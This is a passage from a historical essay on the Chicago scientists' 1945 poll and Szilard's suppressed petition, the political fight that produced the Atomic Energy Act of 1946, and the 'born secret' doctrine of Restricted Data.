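In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, by then the director of the Met Lab, to poll its scientists. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to their group members one at a time. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. According to Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll* (2010), about 250 people were eligible and 150 answered. Daniels (1945) gave a similar turnout of about two-thirds in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, leaving out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent staff.

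| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
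| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. The nearest Thursdays were the 12th, before the Trinity test, and the 19th, after it. Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists* gives the question as being about any new weapons "that may develop", which slightly favours the earlier date.

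The result could support very different positions, depending on which options were added together. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, added the first two and later wrote that 61 per cent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* in 1960 added the second and third, and found 72 per cent for a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Mitchell (2021), in *The First Nuclear Protest*, reports that over 80 per cent wanted a demonstration, which is the total for the second, third and fourth. All three sums are correct, and each includes the 46 per cent who chose the second option.

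That option was badly worded for such an important question. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty stretch of coast, an attack on a naval base, or the destruction of one city before the rest. Compton told Nichols that the option matched his own preference. Yet five weeks earlier, he and the other members of the Scientific Panel had seen no acceptable alternative to direct military use. These positions are easiest to reconcile if he counted an attack on a real target as a demonstration.

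The ballot also had no option to publish the surrender terms first, as the petition asked. Only the first option mentioned saving the lives of American troops, yet it won just 15 per cent. The poll is therefore fairly good evidence that most of the Chicago scientists wanted some intermediate step before full use of the bomb. It is equally good evidence that they weren't opposed to the bomb as such, because the first three options, which together won 87 per cent of the vote, all allowed full use if Japan held out.

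### From Szilard to the file

Szilard didn't want to send the petition through the Army, which he suspected would hold it until the war was over. Franck and several others told him they would sign only if it went to the President through regular channels. Szilard gave in and later regretted it. Franck's name is not among the seventy signers, even though Szilard had accepted his condition.

- **19 July.** Szilard gave the petition to Compton and asked him to forward it through the War Department. The receipt, kept with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) in Szilard's papers, describes it as coming from 67 scientists, three fewer than Dannen's count.
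- **24 July.** Compton passed it to Nichols with the results of the poll and urged him to send it on quickly. He had held it for five days himself.
- **25 July.** Nichols sent the papers to Groves. The order to drop the bombs went out the same day.
- **1 August.** After a week, Groves had a messenger take the papers to Stimson's office. George Harrison put them in a secret file.

Nichols recommended that the papers go to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would encourage scientists with political ideas to stick to proper channels. The comments would have been unfriendly, since he also told Groves that the collected papers generally supported the existing plans. As evidence, he quoted the shares for the poll's first two options and left out the other three. Gest calls this an inaccurate report of the poll, but the fault is in the omission, since the figures Nichols quoted match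 Daniels's.

Szilard had put one copy in an envelope addressed to the President and asked that only the person authorised to open the President's mail open it. Gest found the envelope in the archive, roughly torn open, with no official receipt marks. It contained the sheet with the twelve best-known names.

Stimson was at the War Department on 1 August, the day the petition reached his office, although several accounts, including the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's, say he was still in Europe. His diary for that day, reproduced in Ptak (2008), records a conversation with Harrison and Groves about the Smyth Report, which the government planned to publish after the attack. Stimson was deciding how much of the scientists' work the public could read about. Gest found no record that he or Truman ever commented on the petition.

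Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained in a May 1946 memorandum why the petition and accompanying papers were not forwarded to the President. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of use, and that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to give their views through the Scientific Panel. Forwarding the papers would serve "no useful purpose", particularly as the President was abroad. Truman's absence was a poor excuse, because Washington was cabling Potsdam about the bomb throughout the conference. Arneson's argument about the Scientific Panel was not much better, since the signers were writing to the President because the Panel's members had given the opposite advice.

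No document gives Groves's reason for keeping the papers for a week. Gest believes he wanted to avoid any chance that scientists might influence Truman. That is fairly likely given what Groves thought of Szilard, but it is an inference. Szilard later fictionalised the episode in his story "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which he offers the petition in his defence and the prosecutor has it struck from the record on the grounds that Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

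### What happened to Szilard and the other signers?

On 4 July 1945, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in 1943. The inquiry could have led to a charge under the Espionage Act, but Cherwell's reply, printed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, contained nothing Groves could use against Szilard. Cherwell recalled that Szilard was preoccupied with the international implications of atomic weapons. But when Cherwell raised a technical point from their old work at Oxford, Szilard refused to discuss it because he was now working for the American government. Cherwell described his security as "good to the point of brusqueness". Dannen presents the inquiry as a response to the petition. The timing suggests a link, but Groves wrote on the same date as Szilard's covering letter and had been collecting material against him since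 1942.

The evidence of retaliation against the other signers is weaker. In the same archive file as the petition, Dannen found two undated lists of the signers, which he thinks officials compiled in late 1945 and late 1946. The lists sort people into "Important" and "Not Important", and often record when someone left the project. Dannen concludes that officials drew them up for retaliation. His suspicion is reasonable, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to keep such a list for over a year, but the lists record no action against the signers.

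The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many couldn't get a security clearance, and others objected to the work. But thousands of scientists left the project in those years to go back to universities. To show that signing hurt the signers' careers, someone would have to compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who hadn't signed.

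### Keeping the petition secret

There is much better evidence that the Army stopped Szilard from publishing the petition. After Hiroshima he told the project's security officer in Chicago that he would no longer treat it as secret, and the officer did not object. Szilard wrote to confirm this on 11 August and gave the Army until half past five on the 13th to identify any military secret in the text. He notified the White House on 17 August and sent the petition to the journal *Science*, asking it not to publish until he told it to. On 25 August Connelly telegraphed that he had asked the President to decide the matter. If so, Truman did hear of the petition, but nearly three weeks after Hiroshima.

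Before any decision came, Groves had the petition reclassified as secret. Szilard asked in writing why, and received a three-page reply, also stamped "Secret". The intelligence officer who signed it said he couldn't know what was in Groves's mind, but supposed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed its work. A second letter warned Szilard that publishing the petition would violate his employment contract with the University of Chicago.

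Szilard protested to Robert Hutchins, the university's head. He wrote that the Army was treating as secret anything that might injure "the prestige of any governmental activity", a very different definition from the one Congress had adopted in the Espionage Act. He had opposed publishing even the Smyth Report, and was willing to keep quiet voluntarily about technical matters while the government sought an international agreement, but he was not willing to let the Army compel him. Still, he telegraphed *Science* that he couldn't release the text.

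The Army let the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* print the Franck Report, with cuts, in May 1946. The petition contained far less technical information, and none that mattered once the world knew about the bomb, yet it stayed classified for another eleven years. The Atomic Energy Commission declassified Szilard's copy on 23 July 1957. Gest gives the date as 1958 and Mitchell as the early 1960s, probably because different copies were released at different times.

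### Would delivery have changed anything?

Truman could have received the petition in time to act on it. Szilard handed it over six days before the order to the bomber force, and Nichols had promised, as Szilard understood it, that Groves would send it straight to Potsdam. If cabled, it could have reached Truman by about 21 July. By 1 August the order had been in force for a week, but Truman could still have cancelled it, and on 10 August he halted further atomic attacks.

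The petition's request is a bigger reason to doubt that it would have changed Truman's decision. On 26 July the Allies published terms for Japan's surrender, which promised among other things that Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and the Japanese government did not accept them. Truman could have replied that he had met the petition's main condition. Szilard might have objected that the terms weren't detailed enough because they didn't mention the Emperor. But McCloy, an Assistant Secretary of War, had already failed to persuade Truman to let Japan keep the Emperor, and seventy scientists were unlikely to succeed.

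The scientists would also have reached Truman as a divided group, because the petition would have come with the poll, Nichols's reading of it, and perhaps the Scientific Panel's advice. Clark Clifford, who advised Truman after the war, recalled in 1991 that Truman had told him he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. This second-hand memory was published decades later, but it suggests how Truman might have answered the Oak Ridge signers. Gest lamented that Truman never saw the petition, but agreed with Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for anyone to reverse it.

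If Truman really believed that Hiroshima was a purely military target, the petition might also have made a difference by describing the bomb as a means of annihilating cities, which could have led him to ask what lay around the aiming point. Szilard's 3 July version included that description, but he removed it to win more signatures. Truman could not have learned from the text sent to Washington that the target was a city.

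Delivering the petition to the President would probably not have saved Hiroshima, and Szilard had never thought it had a large chance of doing so. When he asked his colleagues to sign, he told them the main thing was to put their opposition clearly on record. Leaving the petition in Harrison's file did little harm to that aim, because the signatures survived there. Groves did more harm by reclassifying the petition in August 1945, which kept it from the public throughout Congress's debate over who should control atomic energy.

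## What did scientists win and lose in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946?

On 3 October 1945, Truman asked Congress to act quickly on a bill the War Department had drafted for the control of atomic energy. Kenneth Royall, an Army general and lawyer, and William Marbury, a private attorney, had started work on it before the war ended, with help from Bush and Conant. The Interim Committee reviewed their draft and agreed that the new agency's commissioners should receive a daily fee instead of a salary. The bill became known as the May–Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson.

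Truman admitted that limits on scientific communication "may seem drastic and far-reaching", but argued that the bomb involved forces "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts" (Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*).

### The War Department's bill

The bill would have given a new commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents. The commissioners would serve part-time, so a full-time administrator and a deputy would hold much of the power. Civilians were supposed to fill both posts, but the President could appoint military officers if he declared a threat to security, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Anyone who shared atomic information without permission would face a fine of up to $100,000 and a prison term of up to five years according to the museum, or up to ten according to Gosling.

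Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought nobody could hold this commission to account. The bill required it to promote science and the general welfare but included no way to enforce this. The commission would also write its own security rules, which could stop anyone from disclosing the policies that critics might want to attack. The scientists wrote that this left it "virtually immune from outside criticism or review". They had good reason to worry, since Groves had used his power over secrets to suppress Szilard's petition only a few weeks earlier.

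May allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush argued that the United States had to stay strong because, in a "nationalistic world", every other country would want to catch up with it. Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, said that only the military phase of the war was over.

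### The leaders and their staff disagree

Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, found the bill acceptable. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* reported that Oppenheimer supported it "halfheartedly" and insisted that its idea of total control should not become the "pattern for the future". He also told Congress that gossip among scientists was "the lifeblood of physics". In *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, a 1954 letter in his own defence, he recalled that he had acted that October at the request of the Secretary of War.

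Many who had worked under these men disagreed with them. Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". At Los Alamos, where many of the staff felt loyal to Oppenheimer, opinion took longer to form. Willy Higinbotham, a physicist there, wrote to the Chicago group on 16 October that his colleagues were discussing the bill "for all we are worth" but did not yet agree, according to an American Physical Society history.

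The split resembled the one in June, when the panel endorsed military use of the bomb while Franck's committee argued against a surprise attack. In both cases the best-connected scientists sided with the officials they advised, and the objections came mostly from people without that access. But in June the objectors could write only to officials, who were free to ignore them. By October the public knew about the bomb, and scientists could take their case to newspapers and Congress.

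### The scientists go to Washington

The scientists campaigned with some fervour. Time's *The Atomic Age* described them as acting like "the world's guilty men" and reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Most of the campaign was more conventional. By the end of October, scientists at the four main project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

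The scientists at each site had formed their own association, and these groups combined into what became the Federation of American Scientists, which began with a small office in Washington and one secretary. Wellerstein calls the campaign one of the first major attempts by American scientists to organise and lobby for a particular political action. It soon gained much larger allies in the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a union federation), the Farm Bureau and the General Federation of Women's Clubs, which all supported civilian control.

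The scientists' main argument about secrecy was that there was "no secret to be kept". Like the Franck Report, they held that secrecy could delay Soviet physicists only slightly, and they added that it would slow American research too. A New York Times dispatch of 19 October, reprinted in New Zealand and preserved in Papers Past as *Atomic Energy*, included the related objection that American attempts to keep the secret would lead to suspicion and fear.

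May gave way and added a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard testified, as did Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at the Met Lab. They feared that the bill's restrictions would keep young scientists out of the field. The objection was practical as well as principled, because a government that wanted more bombs would need more physicists.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held up the bill. John Snyder, who ran the office for returning the economy to peacetime, gave Truman an analysis of the bill's faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

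It is hard to say how much of this the scientists achieved by themselves. Truman also heard objections from inside his administration, and some senators had their own reasons to resist the War Department. But the bill's backers had planned on a single day of hearings and a quick vote. The scientists' protests helped delay the bill, which gave other opponents time to organise, and it seems unlikely that the bill would have failed without those protests.

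### Senator McMahon's alternative

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman, with Condon as scientific adviser. The members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which Wellerstein (2013) describes in *Liminal 1946* as looking like something the scientists would have written.

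Five full-time civilian commissioners would control the production of fissionable material and the making and storage of bombs. The draft tried to separate "basic scientific information", which anyone could publish, from "related technical information", which the commission could restrict. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that Congress later found this line hard to draw. For example, a measurement of how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons is basic physics, but a reactor designer also needs it. Fermi's graphite figure, which Szilard had asked him to withhold in 1940, was one such measurement.

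Groves opposed the new bill. According to Gosling, he thought its security provisions were weak and gave the military too small a role. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full-time, because he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people. His concern was reasonable, since few leading scientists or executives would give up their careers for a government salary. But part-time commissioners would have depended heavily on the administrator, who under the May–Johnson bill could have been a military officer.

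### The Canadian spy case

In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet atomic spy ring in Canada to the press. The information came from Igor Gouzenko, a clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. Wellerstein writes that Groves was not very concerned, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. But the leak helped him in Washington by badly damaging the campaign against secrecy.

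The scientists had said that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without American secrets, and the news did not refute that. But spies could still save Soviet scientists time, and a senator who voted for openness in the spring of 1946 risked looking careless. Quist adds that the case reinforced an existing fear in Congress that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information.

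McMahon's committee rewrote the bill in April. It replaced the distinction between basic and technical information with a single category, "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about atomic weapons and fissionable material. It also accepted Vandenberg's amendment, which created a Military Liaison Committee to represent the armed forces. Vandenberg's first wording would have let that committee take up anything it thought related to the common defence. After a public outcry, the senators narrowed this to military applications.

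According to Wellerstein, these changes satisfied the War Department and most legislators who had thought the bill too liberal. Writers in the scientists' *Bulletin* still attacked the bill as too restrictive, but few legislators held that view by the time of the vote. The scientists had defeated one bill in the autumn by supporting delay, but by spring the bill before Congress was largely their own, and trying to stop it might have brought back something closer to May–Johnson.

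### The House and the final vote

The Senate passed the bill on 1 June, and the House passed its own version on 20 July. The House required the FBI to investigate everyone who would have access to restricted data, and made death the maximum penalty for betraying it. Both changes stayed in the final act. The House also wanted one of the five commissioners to represent the military. Time reported that when the two chambers met to settle their differences, the senators, led by Vandenberg, who had given the armed forces their liaison committee, held out for five civilians, and the House backed down.

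Some representatives also objected to the Senate's strict limits on private patents, and Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado defended the limits in a 90-minute speech. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* quotes Byron Miller, who helped write the law, on Millikin's reasoning. Millikin had concluded that only the Senate's version would both protect secrecy and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had funded entirely. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

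### Who would run atomic energy?

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the five-member AEC in charge. Under section 2(a), the President appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The section doesn't use the word "civilian", although people generally called the commission that. It kept the commission civilian mainly by barring commissioners from holding any other job, which ruled out officers on active duty. But section 2 also required a military officer to direct one of the AEC's four divisions, the Division of Military Application.

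Section 2(b) gave scientists a General Advisory Committee (GAC). The President would appoint its nine members "from civilian life", and they would advise the AEC on scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development. They had to meet at least four times a year and received $50 for each day of meetings. The section did not require the members to be scientists, or the AEC to ask for their advice before it acted.

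The armed forces did better than the scientists. Section 2(c) required the AEC to consult the Military Liaison Committee about anything the committee considered a military application, including the "development, manufacture, use, and storage of bombs". The AEC also had to keep the committee fully informed. The War and Navy Departments chose its members, and if the committee thought the AEC was interfering with the departments' responsibilities, it could complain to their Secretaries. Either Secretary could take the matter to the President for a final decision. The GAC had no right to be kept informed and no way to appeal.

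Congress also gave itself a strong role. Section 15 set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all atomic energy bills went through it. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts. The scientists had feared that the May–Johnson bill would create a secretive commission that escaped outside review. The Joint Committee addressed part of that fear, though much of what it learned would stay secret from the public.

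Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos, was the only scientist among the first five commissioners, who were in charge of the bomb. The others were David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; Sumner Pike, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission; William Waymack, who had chaired an economic policy committee; and Lewis Strauss, a wartime rear admiral.

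### What the government took into ownership

Section 4 made the AEC the sole owner of plants for producing fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still run the government's plants under contract, as DuPont and Union Carbide had done during the war.

Section 5 went further and gave the AEC title to all fissionable material in the country, including any that a private laboratory might lawfully make in the future. Former owners would receive compensation but could keep the material only with the AEC's permission. The AEC could not supply any applicant with enough to make a bomb, but the section directed it to supply enough for "widespread independent research" as far as practicable, so university physicists could work with plutonium even though they could not own it.

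Congress treated ore less strictly. Private companies could still mine uranium and thorium, but once the ore had left the ground, nobody could transfer more than unimportant quantities without a licence. The government also reserved these metals in public land, subject to existing claims. One clause barred people who had worked on the bomb from profiting by staking claims to deposits they had learned about from confidential information.

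### Patents and compensation

During the war the government acquired atomic inventions by contract, one inventor or company at a time. Section 11 of the Act applied to everyone, including people who had never worked for the project. It treated inventions differently according to their purpose.

| Purpose of the invention | What happened to the patent |
|---|---|
| Only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons | No new patents; existing ones revoked, with compensation |
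| For one of those purposes and something else | The patent gave no rights over the weapons or production use |
| Used in atomic research | The patent gave no rights over the research use |
| Essential to civilian atomic energy | If the AEC found it necessary, the AEC and its licensees could use the invention for a reasonable royalty |

Inventors also had to report anything useful for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. They generally had 60 days to either send the AEC a complete description or file for a patent. Anyone who deliberately did neither could go to prison for two years. Szilard had given his 1934 patent to the British Admiralty by choice, but American inventors in 1946 were required to tell their government.

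The rule on research patents, however, probably helped more scientists than it hurt. Few scientists owned a valuable patent, and all of them could now use others' patented inventions in atomic research without paying the owners.

Inventors had to apply to the AEC for compensation. The AEC would appoint a Patent Compensation Board from its own employees, so the agency that benefited from an invention also set the first price for it. The board had to consider how much of the work federal money had paid for, which weakened the claims of most people who had been on the project. If the government had taken someone's property and the owner rejected the AEC's figure, the owner could collect half that amount and sue for more.

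### Who controlled the bombs?

Section 6 let the AEC make bombs only with the President's "express consent and direction", which it had to obtain at least once a year. The President also decided every year how much fissionable material to produce. He could order the AEC to hand bombs over to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required, or let the armed forces make weapons themselves.

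*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in the online archive The President and the Bomb, argues that this wording concerns only custody, meaning who physically holds the bombs. Writers often cite the wording as giving the President authority over the bomb's use, as it seems to do, but later practice supports the custody reading. Under Truman the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile, partly because officials feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held most of them, but it still needed the President's authority, direct or delegated, to use one.

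Congress passed a long, detailed law about the bomb without deciding who could order an attack with it. Truman had claimed that decision for himself on 10 August 1945, and the Act did not change that. Anyone who wanted to argue against using the bomb would still have had to persuade the President, and the law gave scientists no new way to reach him.

### How the three versions compare

| Say over | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's first draft, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
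|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Part-time commissioners; officers could hold the top executive posts | Full-time civilian commissioners control the making and storage of bombs | Full-time commissioners; the President approves production and can transfer bombs; the armed forces can appeal to him |
| Knowledge | Commission holds all technical information and writes its own security rules | Basic science free; related technical information restricted | Nearly all atomic data restricted; FBI checks; possible death penalty |
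| Ownership | Commission has sole custody of raw materials, plants and patents | Commission controls the production of fissionable material | AEC owns fissionable material and production plants; licences for ore; no patents on weapons |

The scientists gained most on the question of who ran the programme. The final law's secrecy rules were in some ways harsher than those of the May–Johnson bill, which they had defeated. They had protested against prison terms of a few years, but under the new law a jury could recommend death for someone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States. The two sides had disagreed much less about ownership. Both bills assumed a government monopoly over the material for bombs, and the final Act was slightly more generous to mining companies than May–Johnson would have been.

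Scientists also won provisions on research funding and treaties. Section 3 directed the AEC to pay for research at private institutions, and the AEC's research contracts could not restrict publication beyond what the law already required. Under Section 8, a future treaty on atomic energy would override any conflicting part of the Act. Franck's committee would have welcomed that clause, but it had no effect without a treaty. By September 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, was telling Truman that international control was not in sight.

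### A victory for scientists, or for civilian officials?

The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists "succeeded in their broader mission", which is largely right about military control. Young physicists with almost no political experience opposed a bill that the President, the War Department and their own most famous colleagues had supported, and Truman dropped it within two months. Generals lost the chance to run the AEC, and the House could not get even one of them a seat on it.

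The museum's further claim that the Act relaxed restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge is hard to accept. Quist finds that Congress cared much more about controlling atomic information than about spreading it. Wellerstein writes that roughly half of the law kept the openness of McMahon's first draft, while the rest threatened anyone who betrayed atomic secrets with prison or death. McMahon defended the contradiction at the time, saying that the search for a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion.

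The less flattering reading, that the scientists won control for other people, describes more accurately where authority went. The power the Army gave up went to the President, five commissioners and eighteen members of Congress. Scientists as a group got a committee that could only advise, with weaker rights than the military's. Four physicists advised the Interim Committee in 1945 and nine people advised the AEC in 1947, in both cases without a vote.

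It is less fair as a criticism of the scientists, because they had not campaigned to run atomic energy themselves. They had asked for civilian control, free research and cooperation with other countries, and they won the first and part of the second. Their main defeat was over secrecy, and it weakened what they had won. Physicists had beaten May–Johnson by talking freely to senators, reporters and women's clubs about a bill that anyone could read. Future arguments about how many bombs to build, or of what kind, would depend on restricted data. To take part with full knowledge, scientists would first have to pass an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty", and then keep what they learned from the public that had helped them win in 1945.

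## What does "born secret" mean, and whom does it bind?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. The one exception was data that the AEC decided people could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The category applied regardless of who had produced the data, who owned it, or whether anyone had stamped it secret.

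Under executive orders, which are rules the President issues, most American secrets become classified only when an official examines the information, decides that it meets the order's criteria, and marks the document. By contrast, Quist explains that information fitting the definition of Restricted Data belongs to that category from the moment it originates, so the government can remove information from the category but can't add any. This is the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine, although the Act never calls Restricted Data classified.

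The doctrine can also apply to private work. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) quotes President Carter's 1978 executive order, which let officials classify private research only if it drew on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it. The government reads the law as placing no such limit on Restricted Data.

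Government lawyers explained the reasoning in a 1979 brief, which James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times executive, quoted in a newspaper column (Goodale, 1979, *'Born Classified'*). They argued that Congress wanted to stop anyone from disclosing sensitive information before the United States could assess its importance. Anyone might make a discovery about bombs, and it might be in print before an official could read and classify it.

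### Penalties and release

The main penalties are for passing the information on. As the law stood in 1979, anyone who communicated Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could go to prison for life. (The 1946 Act had allowed a death sentence.) Someone who lacked that intent but had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way faced up to ten years and a $10,000 fine. The government could also ask a court for an injunction to block a disclosure before it happened.

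Anyone who wanted lawful access needed a clearance. The FBI checked over 140,000 people in under two years, or about eight an hour, according to *To the Grave*, Roebke's (2021) review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

Senator McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free, but Congress dropped that idea after the Canadian spy case. According to Quist, Congress concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable, and adopted the strictest controls it has ever imposed. Part of McMahon's purpose survived in a sentence saying that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged". But everything within the definition was now secret from the start, and remained so until the AEC was satisfied that releasing it would do no harm. Commissioners had reason to withhold too much, because few people would notice,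 and they could be blamed for a Soviet bomb if they were less careful.

Congress replaced the Act in 1954. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Neither could happen while most of what a reactor designer needed to know was secret.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons data covered | Manufacture or use | Design, manufacture or use |
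| Test for release | No adverse effect on defence and security | No undue risk to defence and security |
| Stated reasons for sharing information | Scientific progress | Scientific and industrial progress, and public understanding |
| Data mainly about military use of weapons | Restricted Data | The AEC and the Defense Department could agree to protect it as ordinary defence information |

The new test for release probably mattered most, because the "undue risk" standard let officials weigh the benefits of publication against the danger. The new law also required the AEC to keep reviewing what it could release. From April 1955, companies could apply for permits to see Restricted Data useful in their business. Information about atomic energy was still born secret, but much more of it became available.

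How much the government kept secret depended on who was in charge. According to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's book, Hazel O'Leary, Secretary of Energy in the 1990s, made the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. She released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium, and most of the secret research on one form of nuclear fusion. The review says her successors were more like her predecessors.

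### A physicist with no clearance

Suppose a physicist who has never held a clearance or taken government money works out a new principle of bomb design from published papers. On a literal reading of the law, her idea is Restricted Data as soon as she has it, even though no official knows it exists and nobody has warned her.

She has probably done nothing illegal so far. Quist notes that the Act doesn't forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data. He raises the odd possibility that she might not be allowed to keep her own notes, because she lacks a clearance. But Energy Department officials told the House committee in 1980 that no law prohibited merely possessing such data. They also doubted that the government could easily make private researchers submit their work for review. (If her idea amounted to an invention useful in weapons, the patent rules of the 1946 Act did require her to report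 it.)

Her legal risk begins when she shares the idea, since showing it to a colleague, presenting it at a seminar or sending it to a journal each seems to count as communicating Restricted Data. She would be guilty only if she had reason to believe that this would injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. That requirement may not protect her much. A George Washington Law Review article, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, argued that the advantage could be as small as confirming what another country already knew.

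Lawyers and historians dispute nearly every step of this reading. During the war, officials had assumed that atomic secrecy applied only to what the government's own workers produced, and Wellerstein finds the 1946 Act vague about whether "all data" went further. Many people at the time thought it did. Goodale argued that "communicate" didn't include publishing. The Espionage Act has similar wording, but Congress wrote "publish" in three of its eight sections on espionage and censorship, which suggests that it distinguished between the two. It is also unclear whether the law can cover a conclusion drawn entirely from public sources, and whether the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press allows such restrictions at all.

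The government has mostly avoided testing whom "born secret" binds. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. Bethe had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, so he was not an outsider. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them, and all four stopped.

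Since 1998 the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's powers over secrecy, has required its Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, whether privately produced information is Restricted Data. The rule fits awkwardly with the doctrine, because information that is born secret shouldn't need anyone to decide that it is. But it gives private researchers some protection from an overcautious official. The first such decision, on 26 June 2001, covered certain information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a privately developed process.

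The category extends beyond bombs to processes like SILEX, which might help someone make fuel for power stations or material for weapons. The definition doesn't distinguish between these uses. The Federation of American Scientists' 2021 review still called the decision the government's most recent use of this power.

### The Philadelphia Story

Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had raised the problem of private work before the 1946 Act took effect. They had spent the war on radar, so they had no duty to keep the Manhattan Project's secrets. In autumn 1945, led by the physicist William Stephens, they gave seminars on the science of the bomb, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report. None was an expert on the topic he or she presented. They wanted to show that any competent physicist could work out the science.

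They turned their notes into a book and sent it to McGraw-Hill early in 1946. Two readers warned the publisher that the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, but then agreed to let the War Department see the manuscript and asked it to confirm that they were free to publish.

The trouble was in chapter 11. The Smyth Report had mentioned only the gun method of setting off a bomb, but the Pennsylvania group added that one could instead squeeze the core from all sides by "implosion". This was a simplified description of the bombs used in the Trinity test and at Nagasaki. Officials treated even the word as secret and didn't declassify the idea until 1951, when prosecutors needed it as evidence in the atomic espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

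The Manhattan Project's Declassification Office had never handled a manuscript from outside. It consulted Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, who saw that the government could ask the authors to leave out every method of assembling a bomb, but that requesting more specific cuts would reveal which of their guesses were right. He urged the War Department to say only that the book didn't involve the project's work.

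Groves wasn't willing to clear the book. William Hutchinson, who ran the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia and accused the writers of having seen secret reports, arguing that they couldn't otherwise have known the word "implosion." Stephens replied that it was in Webster's dictionary. Hutchinson would have accepted a rewritten section, but Groves wanted it removed, and if the authors refused, their publisher would receive a letter of objection. They agreed, on condition that Groves write personally to say that they were not under suspicion. Groves declined, saying he hadn't made any accusations.

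The new AEC inherited the affair in January 1947, and its commissioners nicknamed it the Philadelphia Story, apparently after the Hollywood comedy. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the bomb on the flight to Hiroshima, had heard some of the university's physicists boast about the book over drinks. He found the original chapter in the files and didn't know that the authors had agreed to cut it. He wrote that the matter was "loaded with dynamite" and feared that the commissioners themselves could be liable if they let the chapter appear.

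If the old section was Restricted Data, the AEC also had to recover every copy of it. The authors had sent out 30 or 40, and the publisher had lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens write the names down from memory, but Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people he named.

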